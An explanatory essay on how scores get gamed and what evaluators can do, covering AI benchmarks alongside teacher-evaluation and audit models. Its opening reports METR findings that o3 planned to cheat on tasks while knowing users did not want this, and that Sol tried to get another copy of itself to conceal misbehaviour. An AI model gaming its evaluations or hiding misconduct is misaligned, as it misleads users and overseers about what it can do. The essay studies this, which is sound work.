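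If the rate of detected cheating fell, scores would not necessarily be more reliable, because models might just be hiding their cheating better. In its report on Sol, METR mentions incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If some models hide their cheating better than others, an evaluator who removes only the cheating she detects will favour the models that hide it best.

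After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR also asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably said its actions matched what users wanted. Its cheating on the first task was therefore not a simple misunderstanding.

METR's instructions to solve a task as intended, or not to cheat, didn't help much, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when METR described the task as work that would help scientists and have real consequences. That scenario was somewhat artificial, and METR can't rule out that o3 would behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

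METR pays people to attempt the same tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one case of a person cheating in this way. People also rarely used simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Cheating may therefore distort a comparison between models and people more than one between two models that cheat equally often.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a model's score without breaking any rule. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies developers who use knowledge of the kinds of tasks in a benchmark when they train a model. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data. This differs from training on the actual test questions, which researchers agree is wrong.

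They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r + error.

A is the model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, c₀ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

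Newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on tasks similar to those in each benchmark, using about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. Afterwards the difference was 0.5 points on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. Older models improved much more from the extra training, which suggests that newer ones had already received similar training.

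Equal training closed the gap between old and new models, but large models still outscored small ones, and accuracy still rose with the computation used to train a model. On MMLU, the equation explained 94% of the variance in accuracy before the extra training and 99% after it. On GSM8K, the share rose from 90% to 96%. These results don't suggest that equal training hid real differences by making all the models alike.

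In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the problem deliberately by training copies of older models on the test tasks. The copies then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as newer models had led older ones. When both groups received further training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Newer models probably led on MMLU because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more. Newer and older models did about equally well on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally test which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. But when the models were shown the options and asked to choose one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU the other way, from choosing an option to continuing the text, reduced the gap there from 6.8 points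 to 0.8. If newer models had simply memorised the answers or known more, the format should not have mattered so much.

Unequal preparation also distorted comparisons between families of models. For a given amount of computation, Qwen 1.5 appeared better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. After equal training, all three families followed similar trends and none was clearly better. The original scores could therefore have misled a developer choosing a family to train further for her purposes. They are more relevant to someone who wants to use a model as it is, since skill with the test format is a real skill, but that skill will help her only if her tasks resemble the test.

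Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing AI models equally to the response to altitude training after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for those Games, and the organisers then let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Equal preparation makes gains from gaming more alike, so they cancel when an evaluator compares two models, as they did for Adams and Brown. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this idea on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 further models. They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

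They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the two benchmarks put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order.

The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 for the original models to 0.76 after equal preparation. On average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before preparation and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the largest disagreements shrank the most. For example, the average τ between NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, and the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

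A simple model lets us estimate the accuracy of benchmarks from how well they agree. It assumes that each benchmark measures the same underlying quality plus its own error, that quality and errors are normally distributed, and that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated. The correlation between two benchmarks then equals the R squared of each one as a measure of quality. A τ of 0.52 corresponds to an R squared of about 0.73, and a τ of 0.76 to about 0.93. By the arcsine formula, equal preparation would then raise the pairwise accuracy of a typical benchmark from about 83% to 91%.

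This calculation fails if some models have an undeserved advantage on every benchmark, because the benchmarks would then agree on a wrong ranking. To check for this, an evaluator needs a measure that developers have not trained for. Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, on texts written in 2025, after all the models were released. After equal preparation, the average agreement between benchmark rankings and perplexity rankings rose from τ = 0.48 to τ = 0.74.

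Among models without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, perplexity before preparation predicted the benchmark rankings after it, with a τ of 0.78. The researchers take this as evidence that preparation revealed an existing order rather than creating one. For chatbots, τ was only 0.51. They attribute the lower value to chat training, which tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

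These results may not hold for models of similar quality. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, whereas a buyer choosing between two leading models faces a much narrower spread of quality. Such a buyer also usually can't apply the method, because some commercial developers don't readily allow others to train their models and many benchmarks no longer come with training data.

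Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe a way to prepare models for a benchmark that lacks training data. They first train a model on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, without seeing the correct answers, and they reward it for giving its most frequent answer. Models prepared on half of a benchmark scored almost the same on both halves, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions.

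Under the older method, the choice of training data can greatly affect a model's score. When Wang and Heckel trained one small model on different sets of 1,000 examples, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16%. With their own method, changing the first question altered accuracy by less than 1%. Evaluators who use the older method must therefore give every model the same data, and even then the data may suit some models better than others.

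Wang and Heckel used their method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher on average, though some of that gap may be due to differences in testing, because the results came from different papers. After equal preparation, the gap almost disappeared. One version, which had learned from the answers of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead on most comparisons even after equal preparation.

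### Testing many versions in private

Some developers can also enter a benchmark many times and publish only their best result. The best-known case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains how it works. A user submits a question, sees answers from two anonymous models chosen at random and votes for the better one. A formula like the one used in chess turns the votes into Elo ratings. A model with a lead of d points can expect to win a share

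1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of votes against its rival.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let developers test several private versions of a model at once without having to release them. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release (43 including the Arena's separate image leaderboard), Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none. The paper argues that being able to publish only the best score inflates a developer's ratings. Some of the researchers behind it work for Cohere, which develops its own models and had not previously tested private versions on the Arena.

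The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the ratings are. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest rating among them will be about 16 points too high on average, compared with 12 points for ten versions. A model with a 16-point lead wins only 52% of votes, so the lead would hardly matter to a user, but it matters a lot for the order of close rivals. A single, equally good model from another laboratory will outrank the highest-rated of the 27 only one time in 28.

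In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the critics and promised improvements but disputed several of the paper's claims. It said that all developers may test multiple versions, and that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as users cast fresh votes. It also promised that when a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

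The operators are right that new votes remove luck. If the early votes still count, a bias of 16 points falls to 8 after another 2,000 votes and to less than 2 after another 18,000. But a rating based on ten versions wouldn't be marked as provisional, even though it starts 12 points too high on average. Letting every company test multiple versions also doesn't make scores equal if only large companies can afford to build dozens of them.

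Testing many versions also lets a developer find out what voters like, and fresh votes can't remove that advantage. Suppose the 27 versions truly differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The best-rated version is then rated about 22 points above the average of the 27. Half of that lead is luck and half is real. Users benefit from the real half only if they want the same things from a model as the voters do.

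The version a developer enters may also differ from the one that users get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and changed their policies. More votes on the customised version would have made its score more precise, but would not have shown how the public version ranked.

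### Gaming and faulty tests

A faulty test can also produce wrong scores, even if no model games it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, and the automatic grader rejects every correct solution to 20 of them. Model A can solve 80% of those 20 tasks and 80% of the rest, while model B can solve 70% of each. Neither model gets credit for the 20 tasks, so they score 64 and 56 instead of 80 and 70. Model A still correctly ranks above model B.

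Now suppose B passes half of the faulty tasks because it saw the expected answers during training. B's score rises to 66, and it overtakes A. Without having seen those answers, even a perfect model could score only 80 on this benchmark, so a score above 80 would be evidence of something other than skill. Faulty tasks therefore distort rankings most among the top scorers, which have little left to gain from the sound tasks.

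Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's answers. *Position* (Zhang et al.) looked at 30 language models and found that the developers of only nine reported how much the training data overlapped with test data. For four of those nine, the developers had released the training data, so anyone could check the overlap.

The two problems need different repairs. If the evaluator removes the 20 faulty tasks, which she can do without knowing that B had seen the answers, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. But if B can also cheat on the sound tasks, removing the faulty ones isn't enough.

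METR couldn't always tell gaming from an honest mistake. One of its tasks allows only a small set of operations, but the scorer doesn't always detect others. Models often used forbidden operations and got very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting the weak check or had forgotten the instruction, and left the task out of its count of cheating. In another task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as cheating, although o3 gained nothing from it.

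The reason for such behaviour helps predict whether fixing the scorer will stop it. A scorer that enforces the instruction should be enough if the model merely forgot it, but a model that was looking for a weakness in the scorer may find another.

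## What an evaluator can do to keep a score useful

An evaluator has some control over gaming because she can change how much depends on the score, what the score measures, what agents know about it and whom she checks.

### How much weight to give a score

Frankel and Kartik ask how strongly an evaluator should react to a score when a stronger reaction leads to more gaming. Suppose the head teacher pays each teacher according to her estimate of the teacher's quality, and that the estimate follows a straight line:

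estimate = b₀ + b · s.

The weight b also determines how much a teacher gains from a higher score, since each extra point adds b points to the teacher's pay. In the linear model without noise, if manipulability and the variances of quality and gaming ability are all 1 and ρ is 0, the gains from gaming have a standard deviation of b.

The head teacher chooses b₀ so that her estimates are right on average. Two errors remain. She counts only a fraction b of each difference in quality, so she misses 1 − b of it. She also counts a fraction b of the gaming gains, which themselves have a standard deviation of b. Her average squared error is therefore

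loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴.

A naive head teacher sets the weight b to 1, which would be correct if nobody gamed. She doesn't expect the weight to change how teachers behave. Her loss is 1.00, the same as if she ignored the score and gave everyone the average. Taking the score at face value is therefore no better than discarding it, and it is worse if she also forgets to subtract the average gaming gain.

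A more careful head teacher sees that the scores have changed and keeps re-estimating the weight until it is the best one for the scores it produces, so b = 1/(1 + b²). Frankel and Kartik call this weight the fixed point. It is 0.68, as in the earlier example of biased earnings reports, and its loss is 0.32.

The third rule is to choose the weight that minimises the loss, allowing for the weight's effect on gaming, and to commit to it before teachers act. This weight is 0.59 and gives a loss of 0.29.

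The next table repeats the calculation for other gaming ratios, still with ρ = 0. G₁ is the gaming ratio at a weight of 1, so the loss becomes (1 − b)² + G₁²b⁴.

| G₁ | Naive loss (weight 1) | Fixed point: weight and loss | Committed: weight and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.77, 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.59, 0.29 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.46 |
| 4 | 16.00 | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.28, 0.62 |

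Most of the improvement comes from giving up the naive rule, which gives the score a weight of 1. Under that rule, the head teacher's error is the gaming gain minus its average, so her loss is G₁² regardless of ρ. Whenever gaming gains vary more than quality does, she would do better to ignore the score than to take it at face value.

### Why it helps to underuse a score

At the fixed point, the head teacher makes the best possible use of the scores she has, so if she lowers the weight slightly, she still uses them almost as well. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores noticeably more informative. In the example with G₁ = 1, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 raises R squared from 0.68 to 0.74. The loss due to poor information falls from 0.32 to 0.26, while underusing the scores adds back only 0.03.

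Commitment matters much more if better agents are much worse at gaming. Suppose ρ is close to −1 and G₁ is just above 1/4. Gaming then narrows the gaps between scores, and an evaluator who keeps re-estimating will raise the weight to widen the gaps between her estimates again. Agents respond by gaming more, which narrows the gaps between scores further. At the only fixed point, the score contains almost no information, whereas committing to a weight of about 2 gives nearly perfect estimates.

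Such a commitment is hard to keep. Once the teachers have taken the test expecting a weight of 0.59, the best weight for their scores is 0.74, and the head teacher will be tempted to use it. If teachers expect her to give in, they will game more, and she will end up back at 0.68.

Competition makes it harder to commit to giving a score less weight than it deserves. A college that does this with admission tests will choose students less accurately than its rivals, while applicants go on cramming for the other colleges. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as the likely outcome in a market with many colleges or banks, and suggest that a government might improve on it. A dominant search engine can commit more easily, because website owners optimise their pages specifically for it.

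Multiplying every score by 0.59 instead of 0.68 doesn't change the ranking, so a lower weight makes a ranking more accurate only by reducing gaming. If the distributions are normal, pairwise accuracy in the example is 75% at a weight of 1, 81% at 0.68 and 83% at 0.59. These figures assume that a lower weight reduces what teachers stand to gain. But if the top scorer gets a permanent post, the stakes depend on the value of the post, not the weight. To lower the stakes, the head teacher would have to make the post less valuable or base part of the decision on something else, such as a lesson she observes.

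### When a less gameable score leads to more gaming

An evaluator could also try to make the score harder to game. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that this can backfire when scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms. If gameable variation dominates the metric, a partial fix increases gaming, because the market's trust in the metric rises faster than the metric's exposure to gaming falls.

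For example, suppose a teacher's score is her quality plus λ times the polish of her lesson plans. Polish naturally varies as much as quality and is unrelated to it, and all teachers can add more at the same cost. Schools that pay for expected quality put a weight of 1/(1 + λ²) on the score, so an extra unit of polish raises a teacher's pay by

λ / (1 + λ²).

The incentive to polish is 0.3 at λ = 3 and 0.5 at λ = 1. Lowering λ from 3 to 1 makes polish count a third as much in the score, but schools trust the score five times as much, so teachers have more reason to polish. The incentive starts to shrink only when λ falls below 1. Schools are still better informed at λ = 1, where R squared is 0.5 instead of 0.1. More gaming can therefore accompany a better score, as in the career-concerns model.

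Gans and Kominers find that purifying a metric never backfires when scores instead determine who gets one of a fixed number of places. In the example, how much schools trust the score no longer matters, because only a teacher's rank counts. If scores are normally distributed and a fixed share of teachers get a place, the effect of extra polish on a teacher's chances is proportional to λ/√(1 + λ²), which always falls when λ does.

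They also find that gaming sometimes improves sorting, and that a perfect metric does not always sort best. Whether either holds depends on an index of what they call prize curvature.

### Combining several measures

If an evaluator spreads weight over several measures, agents have less to gain from gaming any one of them. Frankel and Kartik describe a 2020 paper by Ball that extends this kind of model to several measures and asks how to combine them into one score. In Ball's interpretation, an intermediary publishes the combined score and the decision-maker makes the best use of it. An examination board could publish such a score for schools that can't commit to underusing information themselves.

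Suppose the head teacher has two tests, each as gameable as the one in the first example (G₁ = 1), and that skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the other. Her loss is

(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₁⁴ + b₂⁴.

The best committed weights are 0.42 each, and the loss falls from 0.29 to 0.09. If the same teachers are good at gaming both tests, the loss falls only to 0.14, which is still a large improvement because gaming either test now gains a teacher less. But the calculation assumes that she has to game each test separately. If a single trick raised both scores, a second test would not reduce the loss.

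A measure that is harder to game should get more weight. In the example with unrelated gaming skills, a test that is eight times as hard to game as the other should get four times the weight. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history, and less on how much of the available credit the borrower is using, if the length is harder to manipulate.

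Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop cheating if they can cheat in all of them, and it takes up more lesson time. Additional measures also make it harder for agents to know what to work on, and the evaluator has more loopholes to look for. He recommends "pre-gaming" a metric, which means looking for ways to exploit it before using it.

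### Keeping the criteria secret or random

Agents can't concentrate on what will count toward their score if they don't know what that is. Frankel and Kartik describe a 2018 paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how random reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort when agents have several tasks.

In the earlier example of a teacher who divides her time between basic skills and thinking skills, suppose the head teacher can test only one of the two. When she announced a test of basic skills, the school lost half the possible surplus. If she instead tosses a coin at the end of the year to choose which to test, and pays a bonus of 2 per point on that test, a teacher who doesn't mind risk expects a bonus of 1 per point on both skills. The teacher then does one extra unit of work on each, and the school gets the whole surplus.

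The coin toss improves the teaching but doesn't make the ranking more accurate, because the test still covers only one of the two skills. The bonus also depends on luck, so a teacher who dislikes risk will want higher pay.

According to Manheim, keeping a metric secret works if agents understand the goal but can't guess the metric. Secrecy tends to become less effective as agents infer from their rewards what is being measured, so secret metrics work best when the evaluator uses them once and then changes them. An evaluator can also choose the metric after agents have acted, but this lets her favour the agents she likes. Manheim suggests announcing a list of measures beforehand and deciding later only which to drop or how to weight them. All these methods can seem unfair to the people being scored.

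*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, applies the idea to AI benchmarks. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If she publishes a fixed set, a developer has no reason to prepare for anything else. If she draws tasks at random from a private set, the developer prepares for every task it thinks she might use. If the developer overestimates what she knows, this can include tasks she has never thought of.

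Each round of testing reveals some of the private tasks, so the developer's beliefs about them become more accurate and it prepares more narrowly. Testing on fewer tasks slows this down but makes the score noisier, since the variance of an average over k tasks is about σ²/k. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on a multiple-choice benchmark. The evaluator began with 90 tasks, which covered four of the eight skills. The harm from narrow preparation kept growing if she never corrected her selection, but rose and then declined if she kept adding tasks where coverage was poor. The results were worst when she revealed many tasks at a time and corrected slowly, which Truong and colleagues consider normal practice for many benchmarks.

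Their rule of thumb for choosing k would be hard to use for comparing similar models. With 400 possible tasks, a correction rate of 10% per round and a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100 in a model's scores across tasks, it gives a k of about two tasks per round. The standard error of a model's average score is then 21 points. Giving all models the same tasks would cancel some of this error, but two tasks would still give little evidence of which of two similar models is better.

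### Adding noise on purpose

Adding noise to a score can make it more useful if the noise makes gaming not worth the effort. Frankel and Kartik cite a 2018 paper by Perez-Richet and Skreta on the benefits of noisy tests when agents can manipulate them.

Suppose half the applicants for teaching posts are good and half are weak, and that a test passes every good applicant and fails every weak one who is honest. A weak applicant can guarantee a pass by cheating, but doing so loses her the equivalent of 60% of what passing is worth. Every weak applicant will cheat, so everybody passes and the test is useless. If the examiner instead passes 45% of the failing candidates at random, cheating raises a weak applicant's chance of passing from 45% to 100%. That gain is worth only 55% of the value of a pass, less than she would lose by cheating, so nobody cheats. Of those who pass, 69% are now good,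 compared with 50% before.

The examiner has to let in many weak applicants to achieve this, and the method fails if applicants can retake the test until they pass by luck. It also requires that applicants either cheat or stay honest, with nothing in between. In the linear example, where teachers can game a little more or a little less, noise only makes estimates worse. If the head teacher adds noise with half the variance of quality, the weight at the fixed point falls from 0.68 to 0.55. Teachers game less, but the loss rises from 0.32 to 0.45.

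### Choosing whom to audit

An evaluator who can investigate only a few agents has to guess which agents game the most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues) studies this problem for American health insurers, which receive more public money if they report more diagnoses. Reporting diagnoses that patients don't have costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

An insurer can report more illness than another because its members are sicker, even if it games its reports less. In one example from Chang and colleagues, 5% of one insurer's members have a condition, but it reports 10%. A second, more cautious insurer reports 14%, and 12% of its members have the condition. An auditor who ranked insurers by their reports would investigate the second before the first. Chang and colleagues' method instead estimates what each insurer would have reported about the same patients. The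 first insurer would have reported 17% for the second's members, compared with the second's 14%, so the first games more. The auditor can't work out how much each insurer games without knowing the true rates, but she can rank them under the paper's assumptions.

Chang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 agents. When the agents' patients differed greatly, the best version of the method found 86% of the five worst offenders in seven audits. A common method for detecting anomalies found 52%, and choosing at random would find 35% on average. The advantage disappeared when the agents' patients were alike.

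They also tried the method on Medicare claims, but treated US states rather than insurers as the agents. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with the share of outpatient therapy providers run for profit (p = 0.036). This is weak evidence, because they compared the ranking with 104 statistics, and about five of those would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The method assumes that any difference between agents treating the same patients is due to gaming, so an insurer whose doctors diagnose more carefully would appear to be gaming. This assumption would not work for the head teacher. A teacher whose pupils do better than similar pupils elsewhere may be coaching them or may be excellent, and an audit list based on results would include both kinds of teacher. To tell them apart, she needs evidence that only gaming produces, such as the answer patterns that Jacob and Levitt used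 in Chicago.

### Scoring agents as if they had gamed

An evaluator can sometimes give every agent the score it would get by using a known trick, instead of looking for gaming. Equal preparation does this for AI models by training them all for the test. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes something similar for audits of social media platforms.

Suppose an auditor uses software to score how harmful each recommended post is. A platform can improve its average by replacing a hateful post with a rewording that means the same but gets a lower score. Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor group posts with the same meaning and give each post the highest score in its group, so that switching between them doesn't change the average. In one of their examples, every harmful group then has a score of at least 0.85. If a platform's average score is at most 0.20,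 no more than 0.20/0.85, or 24%, of its recommendations can be harmful. With the original scores, some harmful posts score only 0.10, and the same calculation gives a useless limit of 200%.

The guarantee covers only rewordings the auditor has grouped correctly. If she puts a harmless post in the wrong group, it also gets too high a score. Burnat and Davidson tested the method only on artificial examples.

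### Letting agents propose metrics

Agents often know better than the evaluator what a score leaves out. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when an agent benefits from telling an evaluator about a useful metric. In their model, the evaluator offers to pay for a task without knowing how much it will cost the agent. The agent can reveal a metric related to this cost but can't falsify its values.

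Suppose a task is worth 150 to the evaluator and is equally likely to cost the agent anything from 0 to 100. Without further information, her best offer is 75. The agent accepts if the cost is below 75, and earns 28 on average. If a metric identifies tasks that cost more than 75, the evaluator will offer 100 for those and still 75 for the rest. The agent's average earnings rise from 28 to 31 and the evaluator's from 56 to 69, so both want to use the metric. If the metric instead identifies tasks that cost less than 25, she will offer 25 for those and 87.5 for the rest. She gains from this too, but the agent's earnings fall to 23, so the agent will keep quiet about the metric.

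Wang and colleagues prove under more general conditions that agents want to reveal metrics that single out the hardest tasks and conceal those that single out the easiest. A head teacher who asks teachers for suggestions should therefore expect to hear about pupils with difficult home lives, but not about pupils with private tutors. Hearing about difficult home lives will help her compare teachers fairly, but if she adjusts only for what teachers volunteer, she will overrate those whose classes have advantages she doesn't know about.

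Noise can also help when an agent would rather conceal a metric than reveal it exactly. In some cases, the agent will reveal a noisy version, and both sides are better off. But the model is about paying one agent, so it doesn't cover rivals who propose whatever measure favours them.

### Keeping, correcting or dropping the score

Which of these methods is worth using depends on the gaming ratio and ρ. An evaluator can estimate both by checking the quality of a small random sample of agents in a way they can't game, even if that check is too expensive to use on every agent.

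Suppose the head teacher now runs a large group of schools and picks 50 teachers at random. Each of their classes takes two supervised retests, without warning and with new questions in an unfamiliar format. She also has each teacher's ordinary scores from two years. If errors are unrelated across all these tests and each teacher games the ordinary test equally in both years, she can calculate what she needs from variances and covariances:

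- The covariance between the two retests is 100. This is the variance of quality.
- The covariance between the two years' ordinary scores is 120. This is the variance of q + g.
- The covariance between ordinary scores and retests is 60. This is the covariance of score and quality.
- The variance of the ordinary scores in a single year is 220, so noise accounts for 100 of it.

The gaming ratio then follows from

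G² = (120 + 100 − 2 × 60) / 100 = 1.

The covariance of score and quality is 60, and the variance of quality is 100. The covariance equals (1 + ρG) times that variance, so ρG is −0.4, and because G is 1, ρ is also −0.4. The correlation between score and quality is 60/√(100 × 220) = 0.40, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 63%, compared with 75% without gaming.

With a sample of 50, if the errors in each retest have half the variance of quality, a 95% confidence interval for pairwise accuracy runs from roughly 53% to 73%. The head teacher can be fairly confident that the ranking is better than chance, but not that it is much better.

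If she needs estimates, she should correct the scores. If she only subtracts the average gaming gain and takes the results at face value, her average squared error is 200, twice what she would get by assuming that every teacher is average. Weighting the scores by 60/220, or 0.27, reduces the error to 84.

This correction doesn't change the ranking. To improve the ranking, the evaluator can correct for differences in gaming between groups of teachers. Suppose half the teachers are newcomers, who are as good as the rest but gain 16 points more from gaming. Subtracting the extra 16 points from their scores raises pairwise accuracy from 63% to 66%. If halving the stakes instead lowers G to 0.5 and leaves ρ the same, accuracy rises to 70%.

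If the covariance between ordinary scores and retests had been zero or negative, she should have dropped the score. She may have to drop even an informative score if gaming reduces learning by more than better hiring increases it. When she chooses between two applicants, a correlation of 0.40 raises the expected quality of the one she hires by 2.3 points, which adds up to 23 points if the teacher stays for ten years. If coaching makes each applicant's class learn four points less in the year before the choice, the two classes lose 8 points in total and the score is worth using. But if 50 teachers coach every year and she makes only one such choice a year, their classes lose 200 points for each gain of 23.

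Manheim points out that an evaluator who stops rewarding a measure can still use it for feedback, for example to decide which teachers should mentor others. To fill the post, the head teacher could retest only the two finalists' classes. With one retest of each class, she would pick the better teacher 80% of the time, as long as the teachers don't expect it. If she does this regularly, teachers will start to prepare for the retest too, and she will need a new check.
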